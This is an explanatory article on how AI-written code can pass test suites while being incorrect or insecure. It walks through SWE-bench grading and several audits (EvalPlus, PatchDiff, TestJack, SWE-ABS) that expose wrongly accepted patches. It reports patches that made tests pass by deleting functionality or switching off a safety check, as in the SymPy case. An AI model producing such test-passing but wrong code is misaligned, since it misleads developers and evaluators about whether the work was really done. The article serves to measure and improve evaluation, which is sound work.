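# AI-generated code that passes its tests but is incorrect or insecure

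## What a passing test suite shows and what it leaves open

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a large share of new software. Developers and AI companies judge most of that code by running tests on it. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, and a set of tests is called a test suite. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that companies use to compare their models, measure the share of tasks where a model's code passes the suite. Companies also reward passing code during training so that the model produces more like it. In both uses, the suite is a verifier, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects code.

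Models have become very good at writing code that passes tests. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark of repairs to real software projects, was 97.00% on September 1, 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code. Yet researchers who re-examined code that had passed its tests found that some of it was wrong and some was open to attack. They also found tests that reject good code. A very small program helps show how all of this can be true at once.

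### One function, two faults

Suppose an application keeps notes as text files in a folder called `notes`. A developer asks a model for a function that returns the last *n* lines of a note, and the model writes this:

```python
def last_lines(name, n):
    lines = open("notes/" + name).read().splitlines()
    return lines[-n:]
```

The developer has a note called `shopping.txt` with three lines (milk, bread, eggs) and writes two tests. The word `assert` makes a test fail if the comparison after it is false.

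```python
def test_one_line():
    assert last_lines("shopping.txt", 1) == ["eggs"]

def test_two_lines():
    assert last_lines("shopping.txt", 2) == ["bread", "eggs"]
```

Both tests pass, but the function is wrong. In Python, `lines[-2:]` means "everything from the second-to-last line onwards". Minus zero is zero, so with *n* = 0 the function returns the whole note when it should return nothing. A third test with *n* = 0 would have caught the fault.

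The two tests run every line of the function, so their coverage, the share of code that a test suite executes, is 100%. But coverage is a poor guide to correctness because, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a test can execute a statement without checking the behaviour that matters.

The function also has a security flaw. If someone asks for a note called `../passwords.txt`, the two dots lead out of the `notes` folder, and the function returns the contents of a file that the user should never see. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security weakness, lists this flaw as CWE-22, path traversal. Someone testing whether the function returns the right lines is unlikely to try such a name, because no honest user has a note called that.

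Returning the right lines of a real note is a functional property, which concerns correct output on ordinary input, while never reading outside the folder is a security property, which concerns preventing harm on hostile input. A developer can sample ordinary input fairly well by imagining what users will do, but hostile input is harder to sample because the attacker chooses it and needs only one name that works. A developer could fix the zero case and leave the folder exposed, or the reverse, so Kadam treats correctness and security as separate dimensions of quality and does not merge them into one score.

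### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied testing of this kind to whole software projects. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features in short texts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject.

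The team began with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran the developers' tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

Each task therefore comes with two lists of tests and a reference patch, which is the change the developers made. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check whether the issue is fixed. Regression tests pass both before and after the patch, so they check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

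The model receives the issue text and the repository (the project's full code) as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' new tests. It responds with a patch, a proposed change to the code. The grading program then resets the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the developers' test files, applies the model's patch and runs those test files. The patch gets credit only if every fail-to-pass and regression test passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure.

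The median task in SWE-bench Verified has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, so most of the tests check old behaviour, and often only one checks whether the model has fixed the issue. The grading program also runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. If a patch breaks something that a test in another file would have caught, the grade does not change. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, conclude that reported scores may be too high because of this limit.

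SWE-bench Verified, the version behind the 97% figure, uses the same procedure on fewer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and the company kept 500 for this version.

### Plausible and correct

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests used to evaluate it. It is correct only if it meets the requirement for every input the program should handle, and a finite test suite can check only a sample of those inputs. The function `last_lines` is plausible because it passes its two tests, but it is incorrect.

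A patch can also be correct without matching the developers' own fix. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Shangwen Wang and colleagues of 177 correct machine-made patches. The text of 45 differed from the developers' fix, and some changed a different place in the program.

A test suite can accept wrong code (false acceptance), as with *n* = 0, or reject correct code (false rejection). For example, the developer might add a test for missing files that checks for the exact error message "No such note", even though the request didn't specify any wording. A function that raises a clear error in different words would then fail.

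A test suite can accept a bad patch or reject a good one. Both errors depend on the test oracle, which is whatever decides a test's expected result. The oracle may be a written requirement, a reference patch or a person, and any of these can be mistaken or too specific. Adding tests therefore risks rejecting good patches. When every test must pass, each new one can only shrink the set of accepted patches, and whether it removes bad patches or good ones depends on its oracle.

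### How much of the accepted code is correct

A little arithmetic connects these errors to a benchmark score. Let *c* be the share of attempts that are correct, *t* the share of correct code that the tests accept, and *f* the share of wrong code that they accept. Correct and accepted attempts make up *ct* of the total. Wrong but accepted ones make up (1 − *c*)*f*. The share of accepted code that is correct is then

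*ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

If 600 of 1,000 attempts are correct (*c* = 0.6), and all of the correct attempts (*t* = 1) and 20% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.2) pass the tests, then 600 correct and 80 wrong attempts pass. About 88% of the 680 passing attempts are correct.

A benchmark would report only that 680 of 1,000 attempts passed, a score of 68%. That score is the bottom of the fraction, *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*, and it is one number made from three unknowns. Very different situations produce it:

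| Correct attempts (*c*) | Correct code accepted (*t*) | Wrong code accepted (*f*) | Score | Accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 68% | 88% |
| 50% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 74% |
| 36% | 100% | 50% | 68% | 53% |
| 75% | 90% | 2% | 68% | 99% |

In the last row, the score is lower than the model's true success rate because false rejections outnumber false acceptances. A reader can't tell from the 68% alone which row applies. To estimate *f*, someone has to judge the code again by other means.

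People who do so usually take a sample of accepted patches and count the wrong ones. In the worked example, they would find 80 wrong patches among 680, or about 12%. This figure is easy to confuse with *f*, which is 20% because it divides the same 80 patches by all 400 wrong attempts, including the 320 that the tests caught.

The formula also shows why a test suite that works well in one setting can mislead in another. With *t* still at 1 and *f* at 0.2, if a strong model gets 90% of attempts right, about 98% of its accepted code is correct. If a weak model, or a strong one on much harder tasks, gets 20% right, the figure falls to about 56%. Retrying until something passes tends to lower it further, because hard tasks then also end with an accepted patch.

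### What researchers found before coding agents

The problem is older than language models that write code. In the 2010s researchers built programs that repaired bugs by trying many small edits and keeping one that passed the tests. The best-known was GenProg, which used a process modelled on evolution to recombine the edits that passed the most tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

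In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 were plausible, meaning they gave correct output on every input in the test suite. The other 304 had been accepted using the same suite, despite giving wrong output on at least one of its inputs. Only 5 of the 414 patches were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

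The scripts that ran the tests were part of the problem. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, normally to signal whether an error occurred. They didn't check the image. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the copy of PHP that it had just patched. A bad patch could crash the script in a way that the system recorded as a pass.

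The remaining problems came from what the tests covered. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature stopped the failure without breaking any other test. Some bugs were safety checks that triggered when they should not have. The patches removed these checks, and in libtiff this reintroduced a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Qi and colleagues also built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs, including correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18, including correct patches for 2.

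These verdicts were hard to dispute. Qi and colleagues argue that the right behaviour was clear for every bug, and they wrote a test that exposed the fault in each plausible but incorrect GenProg patch. When they gave GenProg repaired scripts and these extra tests, it first produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg's search contained very few correct patches, so *c* was close to zero and nearly every patch that passed the tests was wrong. Current language models are right far more often, so the figure of 5 in 110 does not apply to them, but tests of their code can fail in the same ways.

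In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted for a first programming course. Each program had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and a tool generated the other to reach every branch of a model solution. The researchers had GenProg build patches using the instructor's tests and held back the generated tests to evaluate the patches.

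GenProg patches had to pass every test used to guide their generation, but the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a machine learning term for a solution that works on the examples used to build it but fails on others. Test suites with higher coverage led to patches that overfitted less. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break working behaviour than to fix anything. The students' programs also overfitted, although the students never saw the instructor's tests and were told only how many their program had passed. The instructor's versions of the programs are 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages are weak evidence about large software.

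In 2023, HumanEval was a standard benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764.1, about 80 times as many. ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs for each task, and a program made many variations of them, for instance by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the model-generated code and a reference solution on each input and compared their outputs.

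On this larger suite, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. In one task, ChatGPT's code had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them, but its last step converted the result to a form that does not keep order. The output happened to be correct for the original test inputs.

These results give a rough estimate of *f* if the larger suite is assumed to classify every answer correctly. GPT-4 gave one answer to each of the 164 tasks. Of these answers, 145 passed the original tests and 125 passed the larger suite, so 39 were wrong, and 20 of those, about half, had passed the original tests. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives 60 wrong answers, of which 16, or 27%, had passed the original tests. Both models were tested with the same suites, so *f* depends on the model as well as the suite, perhaps because a stronger model's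 remaining mistakes occur in unusual cases that few tests cover.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, keeping those that exposed known faults, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its result with 764. They also found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions were defective. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected December 31, 1999, because of a missing pair of brackets. EvalPlus would have failed correct code if it had kept that solution as its oracle, so the team rewrote and tested all the reference solutions first. Kadam describes the extended benchmark, HumanEval+, as near its ceiling and likely contaminated, meaning that models have probably seen its tasks in training.

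### Five things to record about a verdict

GenProg's patches, the students' programs and the HumanEval answers all passed a test suite and later failed closer inspection, but for different reasons. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish these reasons. They examined 33 studies and audits, from early repair tools to coding agents (models that work through a task by running commands and editing files), and recorded five things about the method behind each one's verdicts. The table lists all five, with the entries for SWE-bench.

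| What to record | The question | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where did the tests come from, and what did the code's author learn from them? | Project developers wrote them. The new tests stay hidden, but an agent can run the project's existing ones. |
| Behavioural scope | What behaviour do they cover? | Typically one test of the fix and 51 of old behaviour, from the files the developers touched. |
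| Oracle basis and dependence | What decides the expected result? | The developers' tests, in the form that their own fix passes. |
| Execution integrity | Did the tests run properly? | A program reads each test's outcome from a log and counts a missing test as failed. |
| Label adjudication | Who settled disputed cases? | Nobody. The outcome of the run is final. |

For the first row, Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if its pass or fail result guides the choice of a patch, even if the test's code stays secret. Such results can be enough to cause overfitting. Students in the study by Smith and colleagues overfit with only a count of passed tests to go on. For the third row, a model that misreads an issue and then writes its own tests may build the same misreading into both the patch and the tests, so the tests will pass.

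Wu and colleagues do not combine the five into a grade, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, seven hundred tests are of no use if the script checks only the exit code. One weakness of the scheme is that Wu and colleagues filled in the answers themselves, without separate raters working blind, and have not measured how often other people would give the same answers.

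Disputes like those in the last row are common even among people. In a 2019 experiment that Wu and colleagues summarise, Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to judge whether 189 machine-made patches were correct. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 118 of them, or 62%. The developers did not maintain the projects, so they had to infer what each program was supposed to do from much the same evidence as anyone else.

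## Accepted patches compared with the developers' own fixes

If a program behaves differently on some input with a model's patch than with the reference patch, that input may reveal a fault. Programmers find such inputs by differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) used it to re-examine 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three tools that use a language model to try to resolve issues. These tools scored between 53.0% and 62.2%, far below the 97% of September 2026, so their error rates don't describe current agents. Researchers have since audited newer agents, in some cases by strengthening the tests or by asking project maintainers to review the patches.

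### Running every test the project has

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in the repository, once with the model's patch and once with the reference patch, and looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the model's. Some tests give different results from run to run, so they repeated each of these tests 20 times with the reference patch to screen out unstable ones. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding style, such as a stray space at the end of a line.

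Of the 877 plausible patches, 68 failed at least one of the remaining tests. The researchers then searched for differences in behaviour. The table gives the failures for each tool and the results of this search.

| Tool | Plausible patches | Failed a developer test | Behaved differently from the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
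| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

One of the 68 was a CodeStory patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The issue concerned session data, the information a site keeps about a visitor between pages. Under a certain setting, Django had to write this data in an older format. CodeStory's patch did so, but Django's existing function for reading that format could not decode the result. The project already had a test that used this function, in a file that the original pull request had not changed.

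The evidence against these patches is strong, because the developers wrote the tests for their own purposes and the reference patch passes them. Rejecting the 68 patches lowers the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. Running each project's full test suite is a simple remedy that needs only more computing time and some care with style checks and flaky tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a later system for collecting such tasks, does this when it checks a task.

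### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

Even a full test suite checks only what the developers thought to test. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a tool that generates new tests for plausible patches. It skips patches that differ from the reference patch only in comments and handles the rest in four steps.

1. Finding functions to test. PatchDiff runs the project's tests under both patches. It records the chain of calls that leads from each test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself part of a test becomes a target. Developers' tests call this function directly, so the developers probably have expectations about what it should do. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, choosing those with the shortest chains.
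2. Writing tests. For each target, PatchDiff gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests reach it. The model must work out how the patches differ and write a test file that passes under one and fails under the other. It produces ten answers per target.
3. Repairing tests. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results from the reference patch and rewrites the tests so that they pass there. It gets two rounds of repair.
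4. Filtering tests. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise anything other than a target function. It then runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. A test survives only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

The repair step uses the reference patch as the test oracle. When a test's expected result differs from what the reference patch produces, the model changes the expected result to match. This is sensible if the developers' fix behaves correctly, but it also copies any accidental detail of that fix into the test.

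PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed every developer test, so PatchDiff's tests covered behaviour that the projects' own suites did not check. But PatchDiff found no difference in 23 of the 68 patches that had failed a developer test, so it missed about a third of the known regressions. Some wrong patches have probably escaped both checks.

The researchers also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches with a compatible version of Python. PatchDiff exposed a difference in 56 of them, but neither generator exposed any. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Pynguin crashed on most of the patches and CoverUp often failed to set up the project. The generators are also designed to execute as much code as possible, whereas PatchDiff is meant to find inputs on which two patches disagree.

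### A check switched off instead of repaired

One of the differences that PatchDiff found concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `Point2D` class represents a point in the plane and refuses coordinates that have an imaginary part. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it goes, but a user can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. According to the issue, sympy-22714, turning it off made SymPy reject even the point (1, 2), with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." This is the check that caused the trouble:

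```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function `im(a)` returns the imaginary part of `a`. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. With simplification off, `im(1)` stays an expression, which Python treats as true, so the check raises an error for every number.

The developers fixed the condition by replacing `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. Their version raises the error only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero.

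CodeStory kept the faulty condition and put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so the check runs only when simplification is on. The point (1, 2) works in both versions, and CodeStory's patch passed SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff's test turns simplification off and creates a point with the coordinate `I`, SymPy's name for the square root of minus one. SymPy correctly raises the error with the reference patch but creates the invalid point with CodeStory's patch.

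In this case the difference does prove a fault, because the user complained that SymPy was rejecting real coordinates, and nothing in the issue suggests that it should start accepting imaginary ones. GenProg's patches for libtiff had the same flaw a decade earlier. They stopped false alarms by removing the safety check.

The failing test shows the fault directly, and adding it to a benchmark could catch the same mistake in later patches. A reviewer comparing the two patches would have taken longer to confirm the fault, because they would have had to look up how `im` and `is_zero` behave when simplification is off.

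### From 260 differences to an estimate of 11%

Most differences were harder to judge. Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 patches. One author compared each patch with the issue text, the test results and the reference patch, and discussed ambiguous cases with a second author. They counted a patch as correct if it met the issue's requirements without introducing errors.

They classified 22 patches (28.6%) as certainly incorrect and 4 as correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue text did not make clear which behaviour was right.

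Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did. Six fixed the issue for only some valid inputs. Three made harmful changes unrelated to the issue. For example, a Django patch repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The last two had coding errors. One tried to catch an exception using an undefined name, and no test reached that line.

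In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that the reference patch did not contain, and in only 4 from a change that the model had left out. Such extra changes also accounted for 8 of the 22 certain errors. Some may be improvements, such as handling an unusual input that the developers ignored, but tests built around the developers' fix are unlikely to cover them.

To estimate the error rate among all 877 plausible patches, the researchers assumed that the sample was typical of the 260, which would make about 74 of them (28.6%) certainly incorrect. They then added the 23 patches that had failed a developer test but for which PatchDiff had found no difference. The total is about 97 incorrect patches out of 877, or about 11%.

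The effect on the benchmark scores is smaller because a score counts all attempts, not just accepted ones. The three tools each attempted 500 tasks once, and 97 of those 1,500 attempts is about 6.5 percentage points. The study reports 6.4 points in its text, which is closer to this calculation than the 6.2 in its abstract. The abstract gives 6.2 in both the original version and the ICSE 2026 listing.

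Wang and colleagues put the sampling error for the 77 patches at about 9.4 percentage points either way, so the overall rate of 11% could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%. Wu and colleagues add that the extrapolation holds only if the sample represents the rest.

The 51 undecided patches matter more because the calculation treats them all as correct. If they were all incorrect, the result would be about 31%. So 11% is best read as the share of patches the researchers could show to be wrong, and the true share may well be higher.

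### What a difference in behaviour proves

A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib shows why so many cases remained open. Users can save a figure by pickling it, which is Python's way of storing an object for later use. According to the issue, pickling failed because Python cannot store the figure's canvas, an object tied to the window on the screen. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty after loading. The developers' patch looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so it is still available after loading. The issue didn't specify whether the canvas should be available, and Wang and colleagues noted that CodeStory's solution is a common one.

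The four patches judged correct show two other reasons why a patch can behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong. In two cases, the reference patch included changes unrelated to the issue, which the model had no reason to make. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used an invalid input for which the program had no defined behaviour.

Differences from the developers' fix can still reveal incorrect patches when the requirements are clearer. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 257 patches for Java programs that other researchers had labelled correct. In generated tests, 16 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Closer inspection showed that ten of these were incorrect and the other six were false alarms.

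*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of behaviour, each inside the next: what the tests check, what the task requires, and what the reference patch does. A patch that passes the tests is wrong if it breaks something that the task requires but the tests do not check. A difference from the reference patch is not an error if it concerns something that the task does not require. Differential testing finds both kinds of difference but cannot distinguish between them. People could not do so for the Matplotlib patch either, because the issue does not make clear exactly what is required. The scheme also assumes that the tests never check for more than the task requires, which is not always true.

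Their system, TestJack, counts a difference only if the task requires the behaviour. A language model breaks the task text into separate requirements and writes tests for those that the patch may violate. Each test must pass with the reference patch and fail with the patch being checked. A second model then rereads the task, without using the reference patch to infer requirements, and removes tests of behaviour the task does not require. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack rejected 61 of 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6, or 7.6%.

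Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, ran a plainer comparison on the same 500 tasks. They had a language model search for tests that passed with the reference patch and failed with a patch by Claude Opus 4.8, and counted every such test as evidence of an error. The score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. That means 134 of 425 accepted patches failed, or 31.5%. (The paper speaks of 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the fall in percentage points across all 500 tasks.)

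GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar scores before the audits, so the fourfold gap between 7.6% and 31.5% is probably due in large part to the counting rule. The auditing systems also differed, and one may have searched more thoroughly than the other. But the older tools show a similar pattern, with 29.6% of their patches behaving differently from the reference patch and about 11% demonstrably wrong.

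Another result from Ma and colleagues suggests that vague issues cause some of the differences. Patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference patch contributed 26.8 points to Claude's score without a specification, and 17.8 points when the researchers added a structured specification to the issue. They had access to the reference patch when they wrote the specification, so it could include choices that the issue left open.

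Neither rate is the true error rate, because counting every difference penalises harmless choices, while counting only broken requirements misses faults when an issue states few requirements. TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that engineers wrote from scratch, so the low figure for SWE-bench Verified does not mean that it is lenient in general. But both audits relied on language models to judge patches, and these models can misread a requirement just as the model that wrote the patch did.

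### An earlier audit that reported 31%

Before PatchDiff, the best-known figure for weak tests in SWE-bench came from *SWE-Bench+*, by Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024). They examined 251 patches that SWE-agent, an early coding agent, had written using GPT-4 and that had passed the tests. They read each one alongside the developers' pull request and concluded that 78 (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak.

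Aleithan and colleagues' figure of 31% is nearly three times the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated, partly because the two audits measured different things and used different standards of proof. Aleithan and colleagues judged patches by reading them, without running new tests. They also counted a patch as suspicious if it changed different files from the developers' fix, although a correct fix can be in a different place. Wang and colleagues had failing tests to examine and classed doubtful cases as undecided. Judging patches by reading is also hard to do consistently, and Aleithan's 2025 master's thesis on the same audit lowered the share to 24.7%, or 62 patches.

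The tasks also differed, because the 251 patches came from the full SWE-bench, which includes many tasks that OpenAI later left out of SWE-bench Verified because of unclear issues or unfair tests. For patches to the Verified tasks, the share in the 2024 audit was 22.3%.

The strength of the agents probably matters too, since accepted patches from weaker agents tend to be wrong more often. SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 12.47% of the tasks, while the three later tools averaged 58%.

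A rough calculation suggests that the tests accepted about 4% of SWE-agent's wrong attempts and about 13% of the wrong attempts by the three later tools (97 of 720). The tests were therefore worse at catching the later tools' mistakes, even though a smaller share of those tools' accepted patches was wrong. The calculation assumes that the tests accepted all correct patches, that each audit judged its patches correctly, and that the 31% applies to all of SWE-agent's accepted patches. The audits differ too much for the exact numbers to mean much, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed the same pattern on HumanEval.

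## Tests rewritten to catch wrong patches

PatchDiff and TestJack generate tests to expose faults in one patch at a time. A benchmark needs tests that can grade any patch for a task, including future ones. Two studies, both with Boxi Yu as first author, aimed to supply such tests for SWE-bench Verified. The first, in June 2025, found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. The second, in March 2026, found them in 251, and its new tests rejected about one in five patches that the original tests had accepted.

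### UTBoost and the misread logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to read the issue, the existing tests and the code, decide where to add new tests, and write them. The team ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original suite. If the results differed, two team members read the tests and patches and decided whether the original suite had been too weak.

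One gap was in a task from Seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test had missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

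The team counted 345 wrongly accepted patches: 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks that partly overlaps with Verified. The new tests rejected 92 of the 169 Verified patches. The team found the other 77 only by repairing the test lists and SWE-bench's parser, the program that reads the test log. For example, some Django tests print their name on one line, and a description and the result on the next, and the parser recorded the description as the name. Mistakes like this had corrupted the test lists of 271 Verified tasks.

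### Why running a line is not enough

Suppose the developer repairs `last_lines`, which returned the whole note when *n* was 0, by changing its last line:

```python
    return lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []
```

The function now handles zero correctly, but the tests still try only 1 and 2, so they would not notice if someone broke it again. A developer can look for such gaps by damaging the code on purpose and running the tests, a technique called mutation testing. Each damaged version is a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has caught the fault. If every test passes, the mutant survives and the suite may need another test. Here are three mutants of the new line:

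| Condition in the mutant | What changes | Result of the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| `n > 1` | A request for one line returns nothing | One test fails |
| `n >= 0` | A request for zero lines returns the whole note | Both pass |
| `n >= 1` | Nothing, as long as *n* is a whole number | Both pass |

The tests run the changed line in all three cases, so coverage is 100%. The second mutant reveals a real gap in the tests, which a test with *n* = 0 would close. The third is an equivalent mutant, which behaves like the correct code on every valid input, so a test that rejected it would be wrong.

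### Two stages of new tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses both coverage and mutants. Its first stage looks for affected code that the tests never run, and its second looks for faults in code that the tests run but do not check closely enough. The language model GPT-5 writes the tests and, unlike GPT-4o in UTBoost, is given the reference patch.

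In the first stage, the model drafts a broad set of new tests, all of which must pass with the reference patch. It then reviews them for details copied from that patch. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one draft test required the exact wording of an error message. After the review, the test checked only for a few essential words.

Next, a program uses a technique called program slicing to find the lines the patch affects. It starts from the lines the reference patch changes, then looks forward for lines that use a variable set there and backward for lines that set a variable used there. For example, if a patch changes how a shop calculates a price, the slice would include a later line that adds tax to that price. The search stays within one function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project. The program lists the affected lines that no test has run, and the model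 writes tests to run them.

In the second stage, the model receives the issue, the reference patch and the current tests. For each task, it tries to write up to two mutants, which are patches that pass the tests but are wrong in some way related to the issue. Three language models then vote on whether each mutant really differs from the reference patch. If it does, the model adds a test that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, the model loosens that test.

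Another Astropy task involved a file format in which the word `NO`, in any capitalisation, marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it with `NO`. A mutant accepted only `NO` and `no`. The existing tests used only those two spellings, so the mutant passed them even though they ran the faulty comparison. A test that uses `No` catches the mutant.

Most of the improvement came from the first draft, which rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks. The coverage step raised this to 198 and the mutants raised it to 251. Covering more lines therefore helped much less than checking results on more inputs.

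### One accepted patch in five

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. ByteDance's TRAE fell from first place to fifth, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%. The average score fell by 14.56 percentage points (2,184 of 15,000 attempts).

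All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so a few tasks could move an agent several places. The new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.4%, only 3.2 points more than TRAE.

The team also graded 29 models, all using the same simple agent program. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns are calculated from the scores, on the assumption that the new tests are always right.

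| Model | Original score | Score with new tests | Accepted patches that were wrong | Wrong attempts that the original tests accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

The original tests caught nearly all of the weakest model's mistakes but missed more than a third of the strongest model's. This matches the HumanEval results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

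A task can be hard to solve and still have tests that miss wrong solutions. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark in four programming languages, on which the best agent had scored 45.89%. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 of 150 sampled tasks (64.7%), compared with 50.2% of tasks on Verified. The average score fell by 16.46 points. The figures for Pro are less reliable, however, because the team inspected its new tests by hand only for Verified, and Daniel Vaughan's *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken.

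UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, from 10 tasks. Its own count of 26 tasks came from an older set of agents. From the 10 tasks, the SWE-ABS team calculates that its method is 25.1 times stronger than UTBoost. Part of the gap probably comes from SWE-ABS using a newer model and showing it the reference patch. Seeing that patch makes faults easier to find, but it also makes it easier to mistake a detail of the developers' fix for a requirement. The UTBoost team was also more cautious, and had two people review the differences its tests found before calling a test suite weak.

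### A password that is not text

The task django-10973 shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Django can open `psql`, the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database, and has to give it the user's password. The old code wrote the password to a temporary file. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring suggested passing it in `PGPASSWORD` instead. This is an environment variable, a named setting that one program can pass to another, and Python accepts only text as its value.

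Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client* contains this line:

```python
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The function `str` converts the password to text, but Yu, Cao and colleagues report that 25 patches left out this conversion. The omission makes no difference when the password is already text, as it is in all of Django's tests. The new test uses a whole number as the password, so the patches without the conversion fail.

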